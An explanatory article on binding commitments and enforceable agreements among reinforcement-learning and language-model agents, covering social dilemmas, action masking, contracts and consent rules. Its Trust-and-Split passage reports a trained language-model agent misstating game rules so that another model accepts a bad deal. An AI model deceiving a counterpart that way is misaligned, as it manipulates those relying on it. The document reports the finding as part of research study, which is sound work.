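# Binding commitments and enforceable agreements among learning agents

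## Why self-interested learning agents need commitments

Binding commitments let learning agents with separate goals rely on what the others will do. These agents are computer programs that learn by trial and error. Each one acts in a shared environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to receive more. When their rewards partly conflict, the agents often settle into one outcome even though another would be better for all of them. One remedy is an agreement, a set of terms that limits or rewards the future actions of named agents (its parties) for a stated time and under stated conditions. An agreement is binding when no party acting alone can switch off the mechanism that enforces it.

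*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which set out a research programme on cooperation among machines and people, gives an example from traffic. Car A is trying to cross several busy lanes. Car B would make room, but only if A keeps moving and does not stay in B's lane. Both would gain, but B cannot be sure that A will keep moving, so it does not make room. Better sensors would not help, because B would still have no reason to count on A's next move.

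### The Markov game

Researchers usually model such situations as a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. At each time step the environment is in some state $s$, which contains everything that bears on what can happen next. Each agent $i$ simultaneously picks an action from the set $A_i(s)$ available to it in that state. Each agent then receives its own reward $r_i(s, \mathbf{a})$, where $\mathbf{a}$ is the list of everyone's actions, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$. An agent's policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state.

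The quantity an agent tries to raise is its expected discounted return,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\right],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.96$, a reward of −1 at every step for ever comes to −25, and a reward of −2 comes to −50. Many definitions give an agent the same actions everywhere. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, let the available set vary with the state, and that version suits agreements better, since one way to write an agreement is to make the set smaller.

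Multi-agent learning is hard because each agent's rewards depend on the policies of the others, which are also changing. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, describe this as non-stationarity, because whenever one agent improves its policy, the environment changes for the others. A learner that treats the other agents as part of a fixed environment is called an independent learner.

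In game theory, a best reply is a policy that earns an agent the most it can get, given what the others are doing. A Nash equilibrium, where learning might settle, is a set of policies, one per agent, in which each is a best reply to the rest. No agent can gain by changing its policy alone, but the outcome may still be bad for everyone, because the agents might all do better if several changed together.

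A subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter than a Nash equilibrium because the policies must form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that play never reaches. For example, a threat to punish another agent may deter it, and so support a Nash equilibrium, even if the punishment would also hurt the punisher, who would have no reason to carry it out if the other agent defied the threat. Subgame perfection excludes such equilibria. It also excludes equilibria that rely on promises an agent would have no reason to keep once the other side has delivered.

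A social dilemma is a game in which each agent does better in the short term by acting selfishly, but every agent loses if they all act selfishly.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and what learners do in it

The smallest social dilemma has two agents, each of which either cooperates or defects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game goes back to an experiment in early 1950 in which Flood and Dresher had colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and Albert Tucker later added the story about prison sentences. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) and *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) both used the payoffs below in their experiments, with agent 1's payoff listed first.

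| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If agent 2 cooperates, agent 1 gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If agent 2 defects, agent 1 gets −3 by cooperating and −2 by defecting. Defecting yields 1 more in both cases, so it is always the best reply, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Each agent would get 1 more than in this equilibrium if both cooperated.

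A little algebra shows why learning heads for the wrong corner. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities with which the two agents cooperate. Agent 1's expected reward works out as

$$2p_2 - p_1 - 2.$$

Cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2. The total for the pair is $p_1 + p_2 - 4$, which rises when either agent cooperates more. But agent 1 controls only $p_1$, and its own reward falls by 1 for each unit of $p_1$, whatever the value of $p_2$. A policy-gradient learner adjusts its probabilities in the direction that raises its own expected reward, which here always means cooperating less. This happens even if neither agent is hostile or short of computing power, and an agent that understood the situation perfectly would face the same gradient.

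Zhu and colleagues trained two independent learners on this one-shot game with proximal policy optimization, a standard policy-gradient method, and both were defecting after a few iterations.

Self-interested learners can fail to cooperate even when the game repeats and a defector can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds. Foerster and colleagues trained agents in the infinitely repeated game with $\gamma = 0.96$. Each policy consisted of five numbers: the probability of cooperating at the start, and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Such a policy can express tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last move, and two agents playing it would have earned −1 each per step. Over 50 training runs, pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98, almost the value of permanent defection. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas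 using deep reinforcement learning* (2017) reports a similar failure even when play started as if both agents had just cooperated. Cooperation emerged robustly only when the payoffs made it each agent's best action whatever the other did, so the game was no longer a dilemma. The paper's explanation is that learning can reach constant defection, a simple equilibrium, from many starting points, whereas conditional cooperation takes a more particular combination of policies.

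Language models have already learned cooperative habits from human text and feedback, so it was unclear whether they would behave the same way. Piche and colleagues trained open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, relabelling the actions A and B so that the models could not simply recall the famous game. All the models began with rewards above that of mutual defection and gradually fell to it. The finding concerns the effect of independent reward-seeking training on these models, which were modest by current standards. It does not show what the strongest systems would do without such training.

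Self-interested learners tend to drift toward defection, but not always. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action, can converge in the repeated game to a cooperative strategy known as Pavlov, or win-stay, lose-shift. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection for two such learners, depending on the learning rate and the discount factor. Defection prevails when the players ignore experience or become short-sighted. Foerster and colleagues got an average payoff of −1.06 from agents that took account of how their own behaviour would change the other's learning. All of these results need repeated play, and several need a particular learning rule or well-chosen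 settings. A designer who wants cooperation from ordinary independent learners, or in a one-time encounter, has to change the game.

### Why a promise alone changes nothing

Suppose the two agents can talk before they act, and each promises to cooperate. The promises don't change the payoffs. If agent 1 believes agent 2's promise, defecting earns it 0 instead of −1. If it doesn't, defecting earns it −2 instead of −3. Agent 1 gains 1 by defecting in either case. Dafoe and colleagues point out that both players already know everything about this game, so better understanding or communication cannot help. They call the obstacle a commitment problem, meaning that the players cannot make credible promises or threats.

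Trust-and-Split, a second game from Piche and colleagues, shows the problem when agents can send each other messages. In each round, two language-model agents receive private rock, paper or scissors hands. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values it at 1. They exchange one message each, then simultaneously propose how many coins to take. If the proposals exceed the coins available, the game divides the coins in proportion to the proposals. The pair does best when both agents are honest about their hands and the one who values the coins more takes them all. Over many rounds, each agent has the higher value about equally often. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards came very close to the best outcome, earning 49.9 per agent per round, while agents trained on their own rewards earned 27.5.

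The selfish agents reported their hands truthfully and then claimed all the coins anyway. Communication had removed the uncertainty about who valued the coins more, but not the incentive to grab them. When the researchers trained a new agent against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort, the new agent sometimes misstated which hand beats which, and the larger model accepted a split that was bad for it.

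A commitment device carries out the terms of an agreement. It can be the simulator in which the agents act, a program, a payment system or an outside authority. Unlike a promise, it changes the actions available to an agent, or their payoffs, after the agent has agreed. The simplest useful agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires both agents to cooperate and takes effect only if both accept it. Each agent now chooses between accepting and refusing. If either refuses, they play the ordinary game and both defect, so each agent's no-agreement value, the return it expects if the agreement does not take effect, is −2. An agent that accepts gets −1 if the other also accepts and −2 otherwise, so accepting is never worse than refusing and is sometimes better.

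Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation becomes a Nash equilibrium in a game of this form. Their trained agents reached this equilibrium, but their probability of cooperating without an agreement in force still went to zero, so training had not made them less self-interested. The commitment device also didn't remove the bad equilibrium, because when both agents refuse, neither gains by accepting alone. The agents still had to discover that a better proposal existed.

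### Three ways to uphold an agreement

The most direct way to enforce an agreement is to remove the actions it forbids. If the simulator blocks defection for both agents, they can only cooperate, so neither can breach the agreement. Learning systems usually do this with an action mask, which sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the agent samples from its policy.

Payments and penalties change the rewards instead. If defection is fined, an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 0 minus the fine, compared with −1 for cooperating. Against another defector, it gets −2 minus the fine, compared with −3 for cooperating. Any fine above 1 therefore makes cooperation the best reply in both cases. A transfer contract similarly moves reward between the parties according to their actions. A party can still breach such terms, and will do so whenever it gains more from the breach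 than it loses through the penalty or transfer. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish these "soft" changes to incentives from "hard" pruning of the action space.

Agents that will meet again can also keep agreements without outside enforcement, if each would lose more in later dealings by breaking its word than it would gain now. Such a self-enforcing agreement lasts only as long as keeping it is each party's best choice at every step. Reputation extends the idea to partners who have not met before, since agents then have a record of good conduct to lose.

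The word "binding" causes some confusion because authors apply it to masks, penalties and voluntary reward transfers. A binding mask prevents an agent from defecting, while a binding transfer contract lets it defect but then requires it to transfer the agreed reward.

### Who makes the commitment, and on what condition

Dafoe and colleagues also distinguish unilateral from multilateral commitments, and unconditional from conditional ones. A single agent can make a unilateral commitment, while a multilateral one takes effect only when several agents consent. An unconditional commitment fixes what the agent will do whatever happens, while a conditional one makes it depend on other agents' actions or on events. Both distinctions are independent of whether the device is hard or soft. With the payoffs above, these types of commitment lead to very different results.

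| | Unconditional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral** | One agent gives up defection. The other defects, and they get −3 and 0. | One agent will cooperate if and only if the other does. The other now prefers to cooperate, and both get −1. |
| **Multilateral** | Both consent to cooperate, and both get −1. | Both consent to cooperate in stated circumstances and stay free in all others. |

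The top left cell shows why goodwill from one side is not enough. If only one agent in this game commits to cooperate, it just makes itself easy to exploit. One-sided commitments can help in other games. Dafoe and colleagues mention an invading force that burns its boats and a large firm that settles on a technical standard so that others follow.

Conditional commitments solve the dilemma, but they are harder to build than they look in the table. The agents move simultaneously, so each agent's condition must refer to something it can see before acting, such as the other's commitment. That commitment may itself be conditional on the first. Zhu and colleagues object that the resulting space of commitments is recursive and potentially infinite, and that earlier schemes required agents to reveal their strategies or even their source code. A multilateral agreement avoids the regress because everyone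 accepts or refuses the same set of terms. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that most conditional commitment devices in human society are multilateral for this sort of reason, with the legal contract as the standard example.

These categories can overlap. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, each participating US state commits to giving its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote if enough other states do the same. Each state's commitment is unilateral and conditional, and together they form one multilateral commitment.

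Anyone who builds an agreement into a learning system has four questions to settle.

- **What is restricted?** The terms have to say which actions each party loses, or pays for, and in which states.
- **Who consents?** An agent bound to cooperate while the other stays free gets −3, a full point below its no-agreement value, so it matters whether every constrained party had a chance to refuse.
- **What period is covered?** An agreement needs a beginning and an end, and a rule for actions that the parties took before it existed.
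- **What happens when a party reconsiders?** If agent 1 has already cooperated and agent 2 has yet to act, agent 2 stands to gain 1 by defecting, even though it did well to accept the agreement in the first place.

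## Agreements as restrictions on available actions

An agreement that works by removing actions has to name the agents it binds, the actions each of them keeps, and the times and circumstances in which the limits apply. In a Markov game, five parts are enough to write it down:

- $P$, the set of parties.
- $R_i(s)$, the restriction on party $i$ in state $s$. This is the subset of $A_i(s)$ that the party keeps, and it contains at least one action, because the party has to do something.
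- $t_0$, the time step at which the agreement starts.
- $d$, the number of steps it lasts.
- $\varphi(s)$, a triggering condition that is either true or false in each state.

Party $i$ chooses from $R_i(s_t)$ at each step $t$ from $t_0$ to $t_0 + d - 1$ when $\varphi(s_t)$ is true. At every other step it chooses from $A_i(s_t)$, as agents outside $P$ always do.

In the traffic example, the agreement could bar car A from stopping while it is in B's lane and bar car B from closing the gap. It would take effect once A starts to cross. The agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma is simpler. Both agents are parties, each can only cooperate, and the terms last one round and apply in every state.

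A restriction rules out some actions without specifying which of the remaining ones a party must take. In *Bilateral Commitment*, Bade, Haeringer and Renou (2006) take this distinction between ruling actions out and ruling them in from the economists Hart and Moore. A party left with three actions still chooses among them according to its own reward, so the other parties have to predict its choice. The terms determine what the party does only when $R_i(s)$ contains a single action.

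The state also has to record which agreements are in force and how many steps each has left. Otherwise the same state could allow different actions at different times, and the game would no longer be Markov.

### Enforcing a restriction with a mask

A learning agent's policy is usually a neural network that gives each action a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Once an action mask has set the forbidden probabilities to zero, it scales up the rest so that they again add to 1:

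$$\pi'_i(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \in R_i(s)} \pi_i(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in R_i(s).$$

Suppose an agent in a trading game can gift a chip to player 1, gift it to player 2, or discard it, and its policy gives these actions probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If an agreement rules out discarding, the mask divides the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.5. The agent then gifts to player 1 with probability 0.4 and to player 2 with probability 0.6, which keeps the ratio between the two actions at 2 to 3.

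Keeping the ratio between the permitted actions' probabilities can have odd results when an agent strongly prefers the forbidden action. For example, an agent might discard 99.7% of the time, gift to one player 0.1% of the time and gift to the other 0.2% of the time. If the agreement forbids discarding, the mask raises the two gift probabilities to one third and two thirds. The agent's behaviour under the agreement then depends on preferences that training may hardly have shaped.

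In practice the mask usually works on the logits, as *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) describes. It replaces the logit of each forbidden action with a very large negative number, such as −100 million, so softmax gives that action a probability of effectively zero. The party therefore cannot breach the terms, whatever logits its network produces.

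### What the mask does to learning

A policy-gradient learner changes its logits after seeing how well an action turned out. If it took action $j$ and received return $G$, the basic update to the logit of action $i$ is proportional to

$$G \times \left(\mathbf{1}[i = j] - \pi(i \mid s)\right),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. Suppose the agent gifts to player 1 and gets a return of 1.

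| | Gift to player 1 | Gift to player 2 | Discard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update without a mask | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Update with discarding masked | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

With the mask, the logit for discarding receives no update, because the mask replaces it with a constant and changing the network's original score would not change the probability of any action. Huang and Ontañón proved that the masked update is still a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit alone or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, which is all the standard policy gradient theorem requires.

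A mask that enforces an agreement therefore blocks the forbidden actions without teaching the agent to avoid them. The agent's tendency to defect stays roughly the same as when the mask was applied, apart from indirect changes through weights that the actions share. This fits the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, in which agents kept their agreements but continued to defect whenever none was in force.

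A programmer can also make the mistake of sampling actions from the masked policy but computing the update as if there were no mask. Huang and Ontañón compared this with the correct method in μRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game, where agents had to harvest resources on maps from 4×4 to 24×24 squares. On the largest map, agents needed 49% of the training time to solve the task when the update ignored the mask, compared with 18% when it used the mask. Ignoring the mask in the update worked well on the smaller maps, but *Gym-μRTS* (2021) reports that the correct method is clearly better in the full game.

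The same experiments compared masks with penalties for invalid actions. Masked agents reached an average return of 40 on every map. Penalised agents matched that only on the smallest map, with a penalty of 0.01, and on the larger maps they averaged no more than 1 at any setting. Most of the penalised agents stopped giving invalid orders but rarely found the reward. This is good evidence that masks help agents find useful actions among thousands of useless ones, but weaker evidence about agreements. An invalid order in μRTS gains an agent nothing, whereas agreements usually forbid actions because the agent would gain from them.

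When an agreement expires, its mask is removed, and an agent that has trained only under the mask may behave badly. In μRTS, removing the mask after training cut the average return from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to 17.4 on the largest. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found a much larger drop in Craftax, a survival and crafting game with 43 actions. Their best masked agents scored 45.6 with the mask and −0.9 without it. Agents of the same design trained without a mask scored 43.9.

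Zabounidis and colleagues' explanation is that a masked agent never has to distinguish states where an action is valid from states where it isn't, because the mask already rules out invalid actions. The correlation between the network's representations of the two kinds of state stayed at about 0.8 or more. When they also trained the network to predict which actions were valid, the correlation dropped to about 0.4, and the agent scored 43.2 using its own predictions instead of the mask.

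These masks hid useless actions, while an agreement hides tempting ones, so an agreement's expiry need not cause the same kind of collapse. But the cause of that collapse is still present, because an agent that has never been free to take an action has learned nothing about when to take it. A sensible precaution is to train agents both inside and outside agreements and let them observe which condition they are in.

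### When giving up one's own actions helps

Economists studied such restrictions before machine learning researchers did. In *Commitment games*, Renou (2009) analysed two-stage games. In the first stage, all players simultaneously choose which of their own actions to keep. In the second, they see what everyone has kept and play the game with only those actions. A player does not need anyone else's consent to give up an action and cannot take it back later.

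In the Prisoner's Dilemma this freedom is useless. With the same payoffs as before, the choice in the first stage looks like this:

| | Agent 2 gives up defection | Agent 2 keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 gives up defection** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Agent 1 keeps it** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Choosing whether to give up defection has the same structure as the original game. Keeping it is the best choice whatever the other agent does, so both agents keep it and defect. Adding more rounds of commitment doesn't help, because the last agent to give up defection would get 0 instead of −1 by keeping it. The same is true of either agent if both would give it up at once.

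A player can gain by restricting its own actions only if the restriction changes the other player's best reply. This can't happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best reply is always to defect. *Commitment games revisited* (Ishii, 2022) gives a small game in which a restriction does change the other player's best reply.

| | Player 2 plays a | Player 2 plays b |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays a** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
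| **Player 1 plays b** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 always does better with b. Player 2 wants to match player 1, so it also plays b, and each gets 1. If player 1 gives up b, player 2 can safely play a, and each gets 2. Player 1 therefore gains by giving up its best action. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, player 2 plays b only because it expects player 1 to.

Repetition can also make a unilateral restriction worthwhile, if players can restrict whole strategies. Renou showed that the power to commit can bring efficient outcomes in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed number of rounds. Without commitments, the agents defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Over ten rounds, without discounting, each gets −20. If agent 1 gives up every strategy except tit-for-tat, agent 2's best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect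 in the tenth. Agent 2 then gets −9 and agent 1, which still cooperates in the tenth round, gets −12, so both do much better than −20. This commitment needs repetition because in a single round agent 1 has nothing to respond to, so it can't make its cooperation depend on agent 2's.

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved that in two-person games, commitments that respond directly to the other player's commitment can support every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure on its own. These outcomes include mutual cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The players need a device that can read both commitments.

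### Bad equilibria and gradual commitment

Even where commitment helps, players may not reach the better outcome. In Ishii's small game, both players can also commit to b in the first stage, and neither gains by switching alone. In Renou's framework, every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game survives in this way, so the ability to commit adds good outcomes without removing the bad ones.

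*Coordinating by Not Committing* (Dutta and Ishii, 2013) removes some of the bad outcomes with three changes. Each commitment slightly lowers the payoff of the player who makes it, players can keep committing for as many rounds as they like, and a player can declare that it will make no further commitments. Because committing lowers a player's payoff, no player will rule out actions it wouldn't have taken anyway. In one example, the original game's only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 1. Player 2 can secure 3, minus the small deduction for committing, by giving up its dominant action, and the only remaining outcome gives both players 3.

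Their results are strongest when the players' interests largely agree, as in the stag hunt, where two players do best if both attempt something ambitious but each is safer doing something modest. In their version, each player gets 100 if both are ambitious and 80 if both are modest. If only one is ambitious, that player gets 20 and the other gets 90. Joint ambition and joint modesty are both equilibria of the ordinary game. With the three changes, only joint ambition survives, and the players reach it without committing to anything. Either player could force it by giving up the modest action, so a player that keeps both actions available must expect joint ambition anyway.

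The option to stop committing is essential. Dutta and Ishii describe a game with four equilibria where players without this option can get stuck at payoffs of 4 and 3, even though 10 and 13 are available. Each player makes a bad commitment now because it expects to have to make the same one in the next round.

Whether it helps to commit step by step depends on the kind of actions the players have. Bade and colleagues studied two players who each choose a number between 0 and 1 and can restrict themselves to an interval. Several rounds of commitment reach exactly the same outcomes as one round. Ishii found otherwise in a game with five separate actions per player, called a to e. Its only ordinary equilibrium pays 1 to each player, and a single round of commitments can raise that to 2 each if neither player randomises its commitment. Four rounds allow a ladder:

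1. Player 1 gives up e. If the players stopped here, they would get 2 each.
2. Player 2 gives up d and e, which would lead to 3 for player 1 and 4 for player 2.
3. Player 1, no longer worried that player 2 will play e, gives up c and d. The payoffs would now be 6 and 5.
4. Player 2 gives up everything but a, player 1 also plays a, and they get 9 and 10.

The players can't reach the top of the ladder in one step. If player 2 committed to *a* in a single round, player 1 would keep *e* and get 10 instead of 9. When they climb the ladder step by step, player 1 has already lost *e* by the time player 2 makes itself vulnerable.

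These results all come from equilibrium analysis and assume that the players know every payoff and work out the consequences of each restriction in advance. The proofs don't show that a reinforcement learner starting from random behaviour would find the right restriction.

### Learning to sign contracts in the Gifting game

*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) describes an early test with learning agents. Its main environment, Gifting, has three players with five chips each. On its turn, a player either gives one of its chips to another player or discards it. After fifteen turns, the player with the most chips wins a reward of 1, and tied winners share it equally.

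If everyone discards everything, nobody holds any chips and each player gets one third. Two players who trade all their chips with each other tie for first and get one half each. But each would do better by taking the other's chips and discarding its own. Suppose player 3 discards all its chips, and players 1 and 2 each make a single choice that applies to all five of their chips.

| | Player 2 gifts to player 1 | Player 2 discards |
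|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 gifts to player 2** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1 discards** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

This has the structure of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the full game, universal discarding is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, because a gift only helps a rival. Three independent learners quickly converged to this equilibrium across ten random seeds, so they did not become reliable partners for one another. A learner could still benefit from a reliable partner. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one learner with a program that copied player 1's choices, player 1 learned to gift, and the two tied for first.

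The contract mechanism lets players offer each other contracts in addition to acting in the game. At every time step, each player either offers no contract or names a partner, an action for the partner to take, and an action that it promises to take itself. If two players submit the same contract, it becomes binding, and the environment masks their logits so that each takes the promised action. At the next step, all players see which contracts were offered.

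Each contract-signing agent has one neural network with two output layers, or heads, one for choosing moves in the game and one for choosing contract offers. Both heads learn from the game reward alone, with no bonus for signing, so the agents have to discover that a contract is worth having.

Hughes and colleagues first trained two agents that could sign contracts alongside one that could not. The two learned to trade with each other and consistently shared first place, leaving the third with nothing. The researchers then let all three agents sign contracts. Rewards became erratic as the agents competed to be in the winning pair, but the number of contracts rose and discarding fell. In 50 games played after training, players who signed more gifting contracts tended to collect more chips.

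The first experiment is clearer evidence that contracts work, because only the agents that could sign them gained. The correlation in the second is weaker evidence, because an agent that plays well might both sign more contracts and collect more chips. The contracts did not make the group as a whole better off, because the total reward in Gifting is always 1. When two agents rise from one third to one half, the other agent, which never agreed to anything, drops from one third to zero. Hughes and colleagues do compare the growing flow of chips to a rise in economic output, but they warn that the model is a toy.

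In the notation above, each masked contract has two parties, a restriction that leaves each party a single action, and a duration of one step. The experiment shows that agents can learn to form binding agreements, but with such short contracts it can't show how they fare under an agreement that lasts a long time or expires partway through a game. Hughes and colleagues called masking a heavy-handed and invasive form of enforcement, and also tried longer contracts backed by a penalty instead.

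### Choosing what to restrict

Contracts over single actions suit Gifting because the game has only three actions. An offer specifies one of two partners and one action for each side, which makes 18 possible contracts. With the 43 actions of Craftax, there would be 1,849 pairs of actions for each partner at every step. If a contract could leave any subset of actions available, one agent with 43 actions would have almost 9 trillion possible restrictions. Agents that learn by trial and error can try only a tiny fraction of these, so the designer has to choose a smaller set of possible contracts.

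One way to express a restriction is as a range. When an action is a quantity, such as a speed, a price or a tax rate, two numbers define the range. Bade and colleagues point out that many treaties take this form, setting limits on what each country may do and letting it choose within them. They also argue that, in a basic model of tax competition, two countries can slow the race to lower tax rates by limiting their own rates.

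Bade and colleagues also proved that if restrictions lead to an outcome that wasn't already an equilibrium, at least one player ends up exactly at the edge of its permitted range. This happens because each player's payoff in their model has a single peak. A player that settles strictly inside its range could have moved a little either way but didn't, so it is already at its peak and the restriction doesn't affect it. In a negotiation over a range, then, the endpoints are what matter. But Bade and colleagues found that in almost all games of this type, the outcomes supported by ranges that players choose for themselves are inefficient, meaning some other outcome would be better for both players.

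A poorly chosen menu of restrictions can leave a player worse off than having no restrictions at all. In *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024) study a leader that must pick one set of actions from a fixed menu before leader and follower act simultaneously. In one example, both are firms choosing how much to produce. Without the commitment stage, each produces 5/11 of a unit, and the leader's profit is about 0.124 by the paper's formula. The menu lets the leader restrict itself either to quantities between 1/8 and 1/3 or to quantities outside that range.

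The second set has a gap that creates a bad equilibrium. If the follower expects the leader to produce only 1/8, it produces a lot, and the leader would then like to produce about 0.23. That quantity lies in the gap, and the best quantity the set allows is 1/8, so the follower's expectation is correct. A leader that foresees this picks the first set instead, produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081. A better equilibrium, in which it produces 5/11, also exists, but the firms may not play it. Bizzotto and colleagues show that a menu prevents such losses if it divides the leader's actions into unbroken intervals or includes the option of no restriction. In either case, the leader gets at least its lowest equilibrium payoff from the game without commitment.

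Some agreements restrict combinations of actions. For example, two cars at a crossing may each be free to go or wait, as long as they don't both go. Dutta and Ishii describe work by Nava (2008) in which players can rule out such combinations if they all agree, and several rounds of joint restrictions can support a very wide range of outcomes.

Separate masks on each car's actions can't enforce a rule against both cars going without also forbidding combinations the rule allows. Suppose each car independently goes with probability one half. Removing the case in which both go leaves three cases with probability one third each: only the first car goes, only the second goes, or both wait. No pair of independent policies can produce this distribution, because if each car sometimes goes, both will sometimes go together. A commitment device can instead draw the two actions jointly, or let one car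 act first and mask the other's "go" action if the first car went.

Hughes and colleagues expect contracts over individual actions to be too fine-grained in larger environments, and they propose two alternatives. One is to write contracts about an abstract description of the state. Agents that share a fishery might agree to keep the stock above some level, for example, instead of listing permitted catches for every boat and every day. The mask then becomes harder to compute, because a catch that looks harmless today can make a breach unavoidable next week. The device has to remove every action that would leave the parties no way to keep the stock above the agreed level.

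The other proposal is a central agent whose policy the members of an alliance can agree to follow. In every state, $R_i(s)$ would then contain only the action this shared policy selects. Such an agreement covers situations the parties never foresaw, and the mask is trivial to apply. The difficult step is deciding whether to accept, because each party has to estimate what an entire policy will be worth to it before seeing most of what that policy will do.

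## Consent by every constrained party

An agreement takes options away from its parties, so it matters who can reject it. Under the consent rule, a restriction binds no one unless every agent whose actions it limits accepts it.

A self-interested party decides by comparing two returns. Let $\hat V_i^{\text{yes}}$ be party $i$'s estimate of its return if the agreement takes effect, and $\hat V_i^{\text{no}}$ its estimate of its no-agreement value. With such parties, the agreement takes effect only if

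$$\hat V_i^{\text{yes}} \ge \hat V_i^{\text{no}} \quad \text{for every } i \in P.$$

The rule therefore never binds a party to terms that the party rates below its no-agreement value, whoever drafted them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it blocks the one-sided agreement under which only agent 1 has to cooperate and would get −3 instead of −2.

### What consent does not guarantee

The inequality compares estimates, which can be wrong. If agent 1 mistakenly expects −3.5 without an agreement, it will accept the one-sided terms and end up 1 worse off than if it had refused. Errors don't cancel out across many offers, because a party tends to accept the agreements it has overrated and refuse the ones it has underrated. Another agent may also cause an error on purpose. In the Trust-and-Split experiment, a language model accepted a bad split after its partner misstated which hand beats which.

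A threat can make a bad agreement acceptable even to a party whose estimates are perfect. Suppose agent 2 has a third action, sabotage, which leaves agent 1 with −5 and agent 2 with −4. Agent 2 would not normally use it. But if agent 2 can commit to sabotage unless agent 1 signs the one-sided agreement, agent 1 signs because −3 is better than −5. Both parties have consented, but agent 1 is still worse off by 1 than if no one could make commitments. One safeguard is to use a commitment device that does not enforce punishments for withholding consent.

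The rule also doesn't require consent from anyone whose actions the agreement leaves unrestricted. In Gifting, the player left out of the trading pair had no say in the contract and ended up with nothing.

Price-fixing works the same way. Suppose two firms sell a good that costs nothing to make, and its price is 12 minus the total quantity they produce. Without an agreement, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If they agree to produce no more than 3 each, the price rises to 6 and each earns 18. Either firm could earn 20.25 by producing 4.5 while the other kept to 3, so the firms need a binding agreement. The buyers' surplus, which is what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay, falls from 32 to 18, a loss of 14, while the two firms together gain 4.

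Giving everyone affected by an agreement a veto over it would protect these third parties but also block many agreements. In Gifting, it would block every alliance, because one player's gain is always another's loss. Consent can settle whether an agreement is good for its parties, but a separate test is needed to judge whether it is good for everyone else.

### Propose, commit, act

Zhu and colleagues built the consent rule into a Markov game, which they call a Markov commitment game. Each time step has three stages:

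1. **Propose.** Every agent sees the state $s$ and announces an action $m_i$ that it offers to take. Together the announcements form a joint plan $\mathbf{m}$.
2. **Commit.** Every agent sees the whole plan and accepts or refuses it. The decision $c_i$ is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal.
3. **Act.** If every agent accepted, each takes the action it proposed. If even one refused, all of them choose freely.

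All agents are parties, the restriction $R_i(s)$ contains only the proposed action $m_i$, and the agreement lasts one step. The environment is the commitment device. Each agent proposes only its own action, not one for each side as in Gifting.

Each agent has a separate policy for each stage. Its proposal policy $\phi_i$ depends on the state, and its commitment policy $\psi_i$ depends on the state and the joint plan. Its action policy $\pi_i$, which it uses when there is no agreement, depends only on the state. It therefore cannot respond to who refused, so an agent in this game cannot commit to punishing a refusal in the same step.

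The proof that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma uses a strategy in which both agents propose cooperation and defect if there is no agreement. Agent 1 then compares each plan with its no-agreement value of −2.

| Joint plan | Agent 1's payoff under the plan | Agent 1's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 | Accept |
| Agent 1 defects, agent 2 cooperates | 0 | Accept |
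| Agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 defects | −3 | Refuse |
| Both defect | −2 | Either |

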